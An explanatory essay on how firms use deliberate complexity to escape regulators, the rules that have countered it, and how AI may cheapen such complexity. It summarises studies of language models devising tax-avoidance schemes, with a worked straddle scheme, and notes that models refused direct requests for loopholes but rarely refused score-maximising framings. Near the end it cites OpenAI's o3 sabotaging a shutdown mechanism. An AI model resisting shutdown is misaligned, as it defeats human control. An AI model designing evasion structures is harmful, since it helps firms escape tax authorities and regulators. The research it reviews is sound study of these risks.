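There is evidence that reordering a filing can make an AI model assess the company more favourably, because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, asks students to produce this effect by moving paragraphs without rewriting them. The filing's Fog readability score stays the same because the sentences don't change. Levy then has other students try to undo the bias.

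## Which rules against complexity have worked?

A rule can discourage deliberate complexity by making complex arrangements more expensive for firms to create or easier for overseers to understand well enough to act. Governments have tried both, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few such rules.

| Rule | Effect on the firm's production cost | Effect on the overseer's checking cost | Evidence |
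|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ownership layers | Prohibitive above the limit | Falls, since there is less to trace | Measured effects on structure and productivity |
| Limits on product complexity | Prohibitive above the limit | Falls, since there are fewer designs | Before-and-after figures only |
| Economic substance doctrine | Rises, through penalties | Falls once a case is found | Mostly argument and court cases |
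| Reporting of tax shelters | Rises slightly | Falls, since one report can expose many users | Official reviews, with mixed results |
| Banks' resolution plans | Rises if regulators reject the plan | Partly moves to the bank | A record of enforcement |
| Plain language and standard forms | Changes little | Falls for most readers | Measured effects, with mixed results |

### Breaking up the utility pyramids

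By the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled most US electricity through layers of subsidiaries. Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest, had over 150 subsidiaries in 16 states and at least seven layers. State regulators set local utilities' prices but had little power over parent companies elsewhere. Some parents sold engineering and management services to their own utilities at profits of 50 to over 300 percent of cost, according to the SEC's *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report. The Federal Trade Commission spent seven years documenting the industry's practices in 101 volumes, and listed evasion of state regulation among 19 kinds of abuse.

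The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made multistate utility groups register with the SEC. Each group had to shrink to a single connected regional system, with some exceptions, and remove unnecessary companies from its structure. No utility could have more than two layers of ownership above it. *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) compared the industry's structure before and after the act.

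| Layers above the utility | Share of utilities, 1935 | Share of utilities, 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 14% | 59% |
| One | 21% | 39% |
| Two | 28% | 2% |
| More than two | 36% | 0% |

No other rule against complexity has such a clear record of simplifying an industry. In the invented inspection example, evasion broke even at three layers, so a limit of two would have made it unprofitable.

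Pérez-González also tested whether the break-up made utilities more efficient. The law forced groups to give up distant utilities whatever their prospects, so distance from the parent company helps separate the law's effect from other changes over those 20 years. Utilities that became independent produced an estimated 25 to 35 percent more with the same resources, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain below 10 percent. They also lost less energy. Their prices did not change systematically, except that they fell at utilities leaving groups that had fought the law. Those groups may have been defending their ability to overcharge customers.

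These results mostly measure the effect of independence, not of having fewer layers. A simpler comparison from the late 1930s found that utilities in groups were more productive on average than independent ones, but those with four or more layers above them were not. Nobody measured how much easier the regulators' work became. Independent utilities paid higher effective tax rates, because groups had been better at arranging their debts to reduce tax.

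*The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney, 2012) found evidence against the law. Shares in both parent companies and their subsidiaries fell when the law became more likely to pass, which suggests that outside shareholders had benefited from the pyramids. But shareholders would also lose from a law that stopped a group from overcharging its customers, so the falls don't show that the law harmed the public.

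The law's main weakness was the time and effort it took to enforce. Companies fought registration in court until 1938 and the break-up requirement until 1946, and the SEC took until 1952 to finish most of the work of simplifying the groups. The law also still required SEC approval for many share issues and acquisitions long after most of the original abuses had disappeared.

In 1995 the SEC's staff recommended repealing the Public Utility Holding Company Act (PUHCA), provided that state regulators could see the books of every company in a group and a federal agency could audit dealings between them. The repeal took effect on February 8, 2006 (Melnyk and Lamb 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*). Congress replaced the act with a narrower law that gave regulators access to books and records. Opening their books costs companies much less than being broken up, but it leaves regulators to make sense of whatever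 corporate structure they find.

### Belgium's limit on complicated investments

Belgium limited the complexity of products instead of companies. In June 2011 its Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA) asked banks and insurers to stop selling particularly complex structured products, whose payouts follow a formula, to ordinary investors. The FSMA's *Moratorium on the distribution of particularly complex structured products* (2011) sets four conditions for an acceptable product:

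1. Investors can easily look up the shares, index or rate that determines the payout.
2. The product has no misleading or erratic features, such as a teaser rate or a payout that changes sharply after a tiny market movement.
3. The formula has no more than three mechanisms.
4. The seller discloses the costs, the credit risk and the product's changing market value.

The three-mechanism limit does not count features that guarantee a minimum return or smooth out market swings, because the FSMA assumes that these help the customer. A product can therefore pass with three counted mechanisms, a guaranteed minimum and an averaged index value, although a buyer must understand all five features.

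Counting a product's features also misses some that matter a great deal. The French product Fixeo had only three features by Célérier and Vallée's count, so a limit of three might not have stopped it. But it returned all of an investor's money if the index had fallen by 40 percent after three years, and only 59 percent if the index had fallen by 41 percent. Fixeo would probably have failed Belgium's second condition because of this sudden drop.

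Banks that joined the moratorium also had to tell the FSMA the value of the product's savings and derivative components before each sale. If a product costs €100 and its components are worth €96, the remaining €4 covers the bank's costs and profit. Such margins are hard to estimate from outside, so this requirement moved much of the work of checking to the bank.

The FSMA used its tests to keep products off the market. It rejected 20 of the 50 products with new features that it examined in 2017, according to JD Supra's *Publication by the FSMA of its annual report*. In 2020 it rejected 12 of 38, often because their formulas relied on indices the banks had created themselves, according to SRP's *FSMA bans 12 structured products, detects KID shortcomings*. By 2023 products had become simpler and the FSMA rejected none, SRP reports.

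The number of structured products issued also fell by 68 percent, from 203 in 2020 to 64 in 2024, according to the FSMA's *Market trends and supervision of banking products* (2025). The amount invested fell by only 15 percent, to €2.44 billion, so each product that the regulator checked covered more of the public's money on average.

The moratorium was not the only reason products became safer. More than 98 percent of the money raised in 2024 went into products with a promise to repay at least the full investment, but the FSMA explains that higher interest rates had made such promises affordable again. Comparing the results with those of a similar country that had no moratorium would help separate the two causes.

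Banks can also sell products that the limit doesn't cover. Belgians bought €2.5 billion of callable fixed-rate notes in 2024, slightly more than they put into structured products. These notes pay a fixed rate but let the bank repay early, which it will tend to do when that suits it. The FSMA doesn't count them as structured products, because their return doesn't depend on a share, index or other outside value. Fixed rates had also become more attractive, so the notes' popularity doesn't prove evasion. *Belgian regulator defends structured products moratorium* reports that an FSMA official denied seeing investors switch to complex products in other legal forms, but admitted that some kinds of investment had vanished from the market.

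The moratorium is voluntary, and the stated penalty for breaking it is removal from a public list. If a customer holds more than €500,000 with a bank, the bank may exempt the part above that amount. The FSMA introduced the moratorium as a stopgap until it could write permanent rules, but was still applying it in 2024. A lawyer quoted in GlobalCapital's *SFOA* complained that without legal rules, two issuers might get different guidance. A 2010 law had also given the FSMA the power to ban products outright, a stronger threat than removal from the list.

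### Making firms explain themselves

Burden shifting lets a firm build a complicated arrangement if it can justify the result. The economic substance doctrine in US tax law comes close to this. Courts developed it over decades, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Under the doctrine, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

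Suppose a company pays advisers $1 million to send money around five partnerships and back to itself, which creates a $20 million tax deduction. Without the economic substance doctrine, the IRS might have to find a technical fault in one of the steps. The doctrine lets the IRS argue that the company ended up where it started, and a court can disallow the deduction even if every step followed the rules. Adding five more partnerships would not help the company's case. If the company loses, it also owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if it did not adequately disclose the transaction, and relying on professional advice is no defense against the penalty.

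The doctrine mainly changes what a taxpayer has to prove, because the taxpayer already bears the burden of proof in most US civil tax cases. It doesn't help the IRS find the transaction, which is the harder task when examiners are following income through a tiered partnership. Congress's tax staff forecast in 2010 that the new law would raise about $4.5 billion over ten years, but the case for the doctrine rests mainly on its logic and on individual court victories.

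Mandatory reporting helps tax authorities find tax shelters. In the United States, taxpayers and their advisers must report types of transactions that the IRS has identified as abusive or suspicious, and can face penalties for not reporting them even if they owe no extra tax. In Britain, a 2004 law required promoters to report many new avoidance schemes soon after they began offering them. If a promoter sells one scheme to 200 clients, the tax authority can study it once instead of discovering it separately in 200 returns.

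Britain's National Audit Office found in 2012 that the tax authority had used the reports to change the law and close loopholes, but promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year. The authority also had about 41,000 unresolved cases involving schemes marketed to individuals and smaller businesses. Reporting had made schemes easier to find, but the authority still had to pursue each user.

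Promoters can escape a narrow reporting rule by changing a detail of the deal, while a broad rule brings in so many harmless reports that the important ones are hard to find. In January 2025 the IRS began requiring reports of certain deals in which related partnerships increase their tax deductions by changing the recorded cost of their assets. Businesses objected that the rule would burden ordinary transactions, and in April the IRS announced that it would withdraw the rule.

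Large banks face a more demanding form of burden shifting, in which regulators can penalize a bank that can't explain its own structure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires these banks to submit resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans. If both find a plan inadequate and the bank doesn't fix it, they can demand more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses.

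In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks. Four of the five fixed the faults by December. Wells Fargo did not, partly because it had done too little to simplify its legal entities. The agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank submitted a better plan. The agencies did not have to prove that Wells Fargo's structure was meant to hide anything.

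This case shows that a credible penalty can make a bank revise its plan quickly, but not that the plan would work in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. Regulators also have to judge the plans, and long ones bring back some of the work of checking. In June 2024 the two US agencies disagreed about how serious the faults in Citigroup's plan for winding down its derivatives were. Without a joint finding, they could not impose the penalties.

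### Plain words and standard forms

Since October 1998, the SEC has required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a share prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in 2014 that companies' writing moved closer to these standards after the rule took effect, even in annual reports, which the rule did not originally cover. Small investors also traded more in the shares of companies that wrote more plainly.

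Reports have nevertheless become harder to read overall. A company can use the active voice and still describe a very complicated business.

Standard forms make it easier to find and compare particular facts. The best evidence that this helps regulators is that the SEC questioned the largest companies more often once their reports carried machine-readable labels. Belgium is trying a standard form for pension savers. From 2026, a summary of each supplementary pension must fit on four pages, plus an optional appendix, according to the FSMA's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

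Firms may respond to a standard measure of cost by shifting charges to fees that the measure weights less. *Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) describes how Mexico combined the fees on private pension accounts into a single published index. Savers gave the index more attention when choosing a provider, but providers raised the fees that had the least weight in it.

Suppose an index gives a fee on contributions a weight of 80 percent and a fee on savings a weight of 20 percent. A provider that cuts the contribution fee by one point and raises the savings fee by three lowers its score by 0.2 points (−0.8 + 0.6), which counts as an improvement. But a saver with a large balance and small contributions will pay more.

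Gu and Wenzel's model suggests that making it expensive for firms to confuse consumers is safer than helping consumers understand complicated offers. In the model, a firm that complicates its offer loses some customers to a simpler rival, but the rival then has less need to compete on price, so both firms can charge more. Raising the cost of confusing consumers always reduces the practice, whereas helping consumers can lead firms to complicate their offers further. This result is theoretical, and even a rule that reduces confusion may do society more harm than good.

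### Simple rules or detailed ones?

Regulation also creates complexity. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, had 30 pages in 1988. Basel II had 347 and Basel III had 616, according to Georg and Colliard's (2024) slides, *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*. The longer rules were meant to match each bank's required capital more closely to its risks, but they also gave banks more ways to reduce that requirement.

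Basel II let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Under its formula for typical company loans, a bank needed about $9.2 million of capital for $100 million of loans if it estimated a 2 percent chance of default, and about $7.4 million if it estimated 1 percent. Supervisors had to approve the models, but checking them was much harder than looking up a fixed percentage in a table.

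Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied what happened when Germany introduced this option in 2007. Banks that chose it moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules during the same period. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, although the banks' models had rated them safer.

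The pattern is hard to explain as honest error. Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated risk by more. They also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. The option mainly helped large banks, which could lower their capital requirements and expand their lending at the expense of smaller banks. This is some of the best statistical evidence that firms use complicated calculations to mislead regulators, though it doesn't show that the banks made their models complicated for that purpose.

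In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argue that regulators should rely more on simple rules. They compare a regulator to a dog, which can catch a frisbee without knowing physics if it runs so that its angle of gaze stays constant. Complicated rules, they argue, are expensive to apply, depend on models that fit past data too closely to predict well, and encourage people to arrange their affairs around the rules. Among about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis, a simple ratio of capital to total assets was better than the risk-adjusted measure at distinguishing banks that later failed from those that survived.

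That simple ratio's weakness is that it treats all assets alike. If a bank needs $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, it needs the same amount for government bonds as for loans to struggling companies, so it has a reason to choose the riskier loans. Selling insurance against a market crash might also add little to the bank's assets today but cost it billions later. In *The Dog and the Boomerang*, Noss and Murphy (2017) reply that some financial risks move more like a boomerang than a frisbee, and that complex rules sometimes capture them better.

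Firms have also gamed simple measures, as Enron did with the 3 percent rule and Lehman did with its leverage. A simple rule makes it easier for an overseer to check compliance, but it also makes it easier for a firm to see which number to change.

At the 2012 conference where Haldane presented the paper, a central banker named Liikanen asked whether simple rules should replace the risk-based ones or be added to them. Liikanen said that adding them would not be simple but could make sense (Kansas City Fed, *General Discussion*, 2012). Bank regulators chose to add them. Basel III includes a minimum ratio of capital to total exposures, and a 2017 revision limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. A regulator can enforce this limit without finding the fault in a bank's model. Once the revision is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets under its models can't be less than 72.5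 percent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method requires $8 million in capital for a set of loans, a bank with only those loans can't use its own estimates to get below $5.8 million.

Rules can also interact in ways nobody planned. McLaughlin, Sherouse and colleagues argue that a law as large as Dodd-Frank leads several agencies to write rules for the same industry without knowing how those rules will combine. They were writing for the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation.

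Page counts are a poor measure of this burden. Colliard and Georg (2022) treat a regulation like a computer program and count its operators, such as "add" or "if", and its operands, the quantities the operators act on. Consider this invented capital rule:

capital = 0.08 × (0.5 × mortgages + 1 × company loans)

The formula has four operators, but only two different ones, multiplication and addition. If the regulator adds ten more kinds of loan, each with its own percentage, the formula has 24 operators but still only those two different ones. It is much longer, but someone who understands the first version can follow the second. If the regulator instead replaces the formula with "hold enough capital for the bank's risks", the rule becomes shorter but much harder to apply, because the reader has to work out what "enough" means.

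Colliard and Georg applied their measures to Basel I and Dodd-Frank, and tested them in experiments where people calculated risk-weighted assets under various rules. The measures can help a regulator see where a rule is hard to follow, but not whether the extra detail is worthwhile. Colliard's *Why longer regulations aren't necessarily more complex* points out that detail can match a rule more closely to the risks it targets. To decide whether to keep that detail, a regulator would also need to know how much risk it captures and how easily firms can exploit it, as Behn and colleagues measured for German banks.

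## How far does AI cut the cost of producing complexity?

Ownership limits, penalties and product bans discourage complexity by making it expensive or impossible for firms to produce. AI makes complexity cheaper, because much of the cost is the time of lawyers and accountants. A complex arrangement has four main costs, and AI lowers some more than others.

| Part of the cost | What AI can do | What still needs a person or a fee |
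|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | Search rules for loopholes and propose strategies | An expert to check that the idea works |
| Drafting the documents | Write and adapt contracts, minutes and disclosures | Someone with the authority to sign them |
| Setting up entities | Pick names and countries, fill in forms | Owners' names and addresses, proof of identity, registration fees |
| Running and defending the arrangement | Keep accounts, prepare tax returns, draft replies to examiners | Signed returns, bank accounts, professional opinions, lawyers in court |

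A firm that only wants to exhaust an examiner can stack one ordinary partnership on another. It doesn't need a clever idea, as it would to find a loophole that stands up in law. Most research on AI has tested the search for clever ideas, so it is more relevant to tax avoidance than to this kind of complexity.

### Inventing tax strategies

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models can check and invent US tax strategies. They wrote out 36 known strategies step by step, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Each took an expert at least nine hours to construct and verify. Many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour, so at that rate even a known strategy would cost at least $9,000 to construct and verify.

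For each strategy, the researchers also wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked the models whether these broken versions were "viable", the standard a disclosed strategy has to meet to avoid penalties. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. An expert would have accepted none. All three models rejected every broken version when asked whether it was "correct", a stricter standard, but the researchers had reworded the changed steps until the models did so.

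Models also had trouble inventing strategies. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 the facts, goals and relevant law behind each of the 36 strategies and asked them to devise a plan. An expert graded the plans from 0 (unworkable even with substantial changes) to 3 (legal, commercially sensible and able to meet the goals). o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 plans and averaged 1.47, while Claude 3.5 earned a 3 on 7 and averaged 1.23.

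One of o1-preview's successful plans appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one gains what the other loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxpayer owns 80 percent of the fund and each bet moves by $1 million:

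1. The fund sells the losing bet, and $800,000 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other investors put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 20 percent.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet, and only $200,000 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can report a loss of $600,000. Selling both bets in the same year gets around a restriction that Congress placed on straddles. The other investors have to report a gain of $600,000, so the plan saves tax overall only if they pay a lower rate.

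These models produced ideas cheaply but did not remove the need for an expert. Since 11 of the 36 plans were good, someone would have to check three or four to find one that works, and the models could not do that checking reliably. When newer models graded a sample of the plans, their grades matched the expert's only loosely. The test was also easier than real tax planning in one respect, because the researchers supplied the relevant passages of law. But o1-preview and Claude 3.5 date from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced them, so their scores are a starting point for measuring progress.

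### Searching rules for loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a wider range of rules. They rebuilt 32 real rule sets, including securities regulations and airline ticket terms, as they stood before anyone closed their known loopholes. They then trained a small model to maximize its score under each set, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, they added a rule against it and continued. The model's strategies matched 61 percent of the fixes that institutions had made in real life.

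The same model matched 54 percent without any training when the researchers let it make as many attempts as the trained model, so training was not the main reason for this success. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes, since they are public. But the trained model found about half of the loopholes in rules that the researchers had invented, so memory can't explain all of its success.

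Another AI model judged whether a strategy matched a fix, and human reviewers agreed with it in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The study shows that a cheap model can find many loopholes, but since the outcomes were simulated, it doesn't show that a firm could profit from them. Safety training would do little to stop a firm. The model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked for the highest score.

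In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) turned parts of tax and company law into computer code and had a program search possible corporate structures. The search starts with a US technology company that owns one patent. At each step, the program can add a subsidiary, license the patent to another company in the group, or transfer ownership of it. They compared only structures that earned the same revenue from customers in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, so large differences in profit had to come from tax.

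A second program identified what the tax-saving structures had in common. The most profitable ones relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law. An Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. This arrangement is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

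The researchers gave the program a head start by choosing the laws with this scheme in mind and translating them into code by hand. They call this coding the main bottleneck, because the language models they tried did not do it well enough. They also looked for the shortest version of each scheme, whereas real schemes, they note, include unnecessary steps as camouflage. A firm could have a similar program add those steps at almost no cost.

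Models did much worse when they had to find one particular flaw (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025, *Legal Zero-Days*). The paper's title refers to "zero-day" software flaws, which attackers can use before anyone has fixed them. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone finds it and takes weeks or months to repair. In 2017, for example, Australians discovered that some members of parliament held a second citizenship, which the constitution had forbidden since 1901. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister and disrupted the government for about 18 months.

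To test whether AI models could find flaws in legislation, lawyers planted flaws in real laws, spending three to ten hours on each. In one case, they narrowed some definitions so that the law no longer prohibited conduct most readers would assume was illegal. Of the six models tested, all from mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10 percent, and o4-mini scored lowest, at 1.85 percent. The margins of error are larger than the scores, so the ranking is unreliable.

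The design of the tests explains much of the gap between 10 percent and 61 percent. Sadler and Sherburn accepted only one answer to each puzzle. Liu and colleagues let a model make many attempts and counted any that matched one of several known fixes. A firm's task is more like the second test, because the firm can try many ideas and needs only one to work.

### When the rules are computer code

If somebody coded all of tax law by hand once, that work would no longer hold back shelter designers. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, argues that this is becoming realistic and would have benefits. In 2017, for instance, Congress created a tax credit that some people could claim only if they earned less than a certain amount, but the same law set that amount to zero. Running the draft law as a program would have exposed the mistake.

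The same kind of test could expose gaps that favour taxpayers. Lawsky describes the law's complexity as a friction that makes new shelters hard to find. Once the law is written as code, the cost of developing one more shelter could fall to "essentially nothing". A firm could sell one until the IRS shut it down, then release the next. It would not have to wait for the government to code the law, because private firms can do that themselves.

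This is a prediction, and even with code, somebody would still have to decide what counts as a gift or as income, and a court might reject a scheme that follows every rule. But others expect something similar. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, suggests that machines can find loopholes "before the lawyers do". *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of notes for practising lawyers, describes an interview in which Shapiro gives the example of debt agreements, which lawyers have long searched for underused clauses.

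Clear rules may also encourage firms to go right up to the legal limit. Xufeng He (2026) explored this in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* by simulating markets of 80 firms. The firms learn by trial and error whether it is profitable to exceed a standard, barely meet it or break it, and they can copy profitable rivals. The share of firms that ended up just inside the limit was 36.7 percent under vague rules and 41.1 percent under machine-readable ones. The share breaking the rules also rose, from 22.3 to 27.1 percent.

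These firms are simulated, and the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, including that machine-readable rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more. When the rules only gave a more precise signal of whether a firm complied, the share of firms just inside the limit was 37.6 percent, so the other assumptions produce most of the increase. Making audits partly random and checking separately for actual harm reduced the share from 41.1 to 38.0 percent without a larger audit budget.

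### Documents, companies and signatures

AI probably saves the most work in drafting. The partnership agreement for a tenth tier differs little from the one for the ninth, and a language model can adapt the earlier agreement in minutes. Companies already seem to use AI to write parts of their annual reports, and some reportedly draft filings so that investors' AI models miss bad news. But copying a contract took little work before AI, and well-advised owners were already building partnerships with 20 or more tiers.

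Andres Knobel, a researcher at the financial transparency campaign group Tax Justice Network, expects AI to design whole ownership schemes. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article for anti-money-laundering specialists, Knobel writes that someone trying to hide could use AI to plan layers of companies and trusts, and to invent owners with fabricated passport images. Knobel also imagines AI systems that set up companies without any human owner, but admits that this sounds like science fiction.

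An earlier Tax Justice Network article makes a more cautious claim about automated registration. It compares the practice to the existing trade in "shelf companies", which people register in bulk to sell later, and does not present it as a completely new kind of risk.

Even without AI, a person can set up a company online in Estonia in under two hours, so setting up 20 would take less than 40 hours. AI can't supply a real owner, though, and the British registration form, for example, includes the name and address of every initial shareholder. Knobel proposes that a person should have to appear before an official whenever someone forms or buys a company. That requirement would matter more as the paperwork gets easier, because the visit would become a larger share of the work.

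Running and defending a complex structure also requires people to take responsibility for it. AI can prepare a tax return for each partnership and draft answers to an examiner's questions, but somebody has to sign the return and may face penalties if it is wrong. Professional opinions also need a signature. AI could have drafted the legal opinion that Lehman wanted for Repo 105, but it could not have made a US law firm sign it.

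### Opaque algorithms as a shield

Overseers may also struggle to understand an AI system itself. A lender that replaces a simple scorecard with a machine-learning model makes its decisions harder to follow without creating any extra companies or contracts. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that decision-makers can use such opacity to avoid accountability.

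Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that decide on loans, jobs or housing as agents of the public, because the law requires them to decide without discrimination. The public sees the decisions but not how much care went into the system. A company can therefore save money by tolerating errors or bias, which then gives it a reason to resist disclosure. It will usually say that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these concerns are sometimes genuine but think companies exaggerate them.

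A model that nobody fully understands gives a company further "cover" for withholding facts that people could understand, such as what the model is meant to predict and which data went into it. Companies may even choose an inscrutable model when a transparent one would work nearly as well. That would be deliberate complexity if the company wanted to avoid scrutiny, but it might only want slightly more accurate decisions. Cofone and Strandburg make a legal argument and do not measure how often companies do this.

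One proposed remedy starts with the system's errors, which a company can disclose without revealing how the model works. A system that is wrong about 10 percent of applicants overall might be wrong about 3 percent of one group and 35 percent of another. The company would then have to explain the difference or disclose more. This form of burden shifting works even if the overseer can't follow the model's calculations.

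### How cheap could complexity become?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on one PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a drop of about 750-fold.

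Tax planning differs from a science test, and the price of running a model was probably never the main obstacle. Even in 2025, a model's answer cost very little compared with nine hours of a tax lawyer's time. The share of the lawyer's work that a model can do unchecked matters more.

Fees and identity checks also limit how far costs can fall. In the invented inspection example, each layer of ownership cost a firm $10,000. Suppose $8,000 of this pays for professional work and $2,000 for fees and other things AI can't replace. If the $8,000 fell 13-fold a year, a layer would cost about $2,600 after one year and $2,050 after two, and hardly any less after that. The table shows what this would mean for a firm that evades $1 million in tax and an overseer that stops each examination after 100 hours.

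| Cost of each layer | Most profitable number of layers | Chance of detection | Hours per examination needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 23 | 7% | 345 |
| $2,000 | 58 | 3% | 1,594 |
| $200 | 195 | 1% | about 15,700 |

Cutting the cost of a layer to a fifth makes deterrence more than four times as expensive for the overseer, even though complexity is still far from free. The last row shows what could happen if the fees and checks nearly disappeared too. These figures assume the overseer still needs 20 hours to check each layer, but AI might also reduce that time.

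The savings may change little for the richest firms, which can already afford any structure they want. Cheaper advice matters more to smaller firms. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a scheme that costs $1 million to arrange is worthwhile only if the deduction it creates exceeds about $4.8 million, ignoring the risk of getting caught. If AI cut the cost to $100,000, a deduction of about $480,000 would be enough. Lawsky also expects that people with less tax expertise could develop and defend shelters. Overseers might therefore face many more schemes of modest size, as well as more elaborate versions of the ones they already know.

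### Has any firm used AI to confuse an overseer?

None of these researchers and campaigners documents a case. Lawsky thinks people probably already use computers to create tax shelters, but names no firm. The companies that reportedly write filings for AI readers are trying to influence investors. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026) describes clients who bring their accountants false tax ideas from AI. The accountants have to debunk these ideas before they trigger an audit, so here AI seems to be confusing taxpayers and attracting scrutiny.

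The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that firms aren't doing this. As Lawsky points out, a firm that had found a way to generate shelters would want to keep it secret, and it would be very hard to prove that a computer had helped. The best evidence would be the firm's instructions to the model. A manager who types a request to make a structure harder to trace probably leaves a record, whereas asking a lawyer in conversation may not.

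## Would understanding stay costly for overseers who also have AI?

Cheap complexity harms oversight only if understanding it stays expensive, and overseers can use AI too. The case for expecting oversight to fail anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms will have superintelligent AI, which outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and it will obey its owner.
2. That AI will make complexity nearly free to produce.
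3. Checking a complex arrangement will stay expensive.
4. An overseer can't police an arrangement that it can't afford to check.
5. Therefore, firms will be able to escape oversight whenever they like.

No such AI exists yet, so the whole argument is an extrapolation, but present-day AI provides some evidence on each premise.

A firm that asks an AI agent to confuse the tax authority can't be sure the agent will obey, and the agent might confuse the firm too. Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that developers train AI agents to pursue goals but can't be sure which goals the agents end up with. One model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user hire an assassin to deal with a spouse. Another, OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

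Disobedient AI wouldn't make oversight easier. If it hid money for its own reasons, investigators would find no manager's instructions to use as evidence, and overseers would have to worry about whether their own AI obeyed them. The argument doesn't really depend on superintelligence, since today's AI can already draft the documents for another tier of partnerships.

Complexity will probably become very cheap, though registration fees and identity checks will keep it from becoming free. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero by reading the rules, assessing risks and writing reports. A firm with 200 partnerships could then easily keep up with 200 sets of tax forms. Ohm expects some steps, such as scrutiny by a board, to be hard to automate fully because they require people to deal with each other.

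### When both costs fall

The cost of checking matters mainly in comparison with the cost of production. The invented overseer in the inspection example examines 400 of 1,000 firms for *h* hours each. Evasion saves a firm $1 million in tax but costs it $4 million if the overseer catches it. Suppose each layer of ownership costs *c* million dollars to create and takes *k* hours to check, on top of 100 hours for the firm itself. An evading firm with *L* layers then expects to gain, in millions of dollars,

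1 − 1.6*h*/(100 + *kL*) − *cL*

The middle term is the expected penalty. It multiplies the 40 percent chance of an examination by $4 million and by the share of the structure that the examiner has time to see. The firm picks the number of layers that gains it the most. Even that best gain falls to zero, so that evasion stops paying, when

*h* = (1 + 100*r*)²/(6.4*r*), where *r* = *c*/*k*

Production and checking costs affect this threshold only through their ratio, *r*. The table shows what happens if AI makes people ten times as productive at the work it can help with.

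| Case | Cost to create a layer | Hours to check a layer | Most profitable number of layers | Chance of detection in a 100-hour examination system | Hours per examination needed to deter evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10,000 | 20 | 23 | 7% | 345 |
| AI cuts both costs equally | $1,000 | 2 | 233 | 7% | 345 |
| A quarter of checking stays fixed | $1,000 | 6.5 | 142 | 4% | 1,047 |
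| A quarter of checking and a fifth of production stay fixed | $2,800 | 6.5 | 78 | 7% | 395 |

When AI makes layers ten times cheaper to add and ten times faster to review, the firm spends about as much on them as before and gets ten times as many. The extra layers cancel out the overseer's gain in speed, leaving it no better or worse off. Similarly, buyers with more attention to spare can end up facing more complicated products.

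The pessimistic conclusion holds only when AI speeds up all of the production work but only part of the checking. If AI made people ten times as productive, the overseer would then need three times as many hours to deter evasion. If it made them a hundred times as productive, the overseer would need about 8,100 hours per examination, but only about 420 if AI also left a fifth of the production work unchanged.

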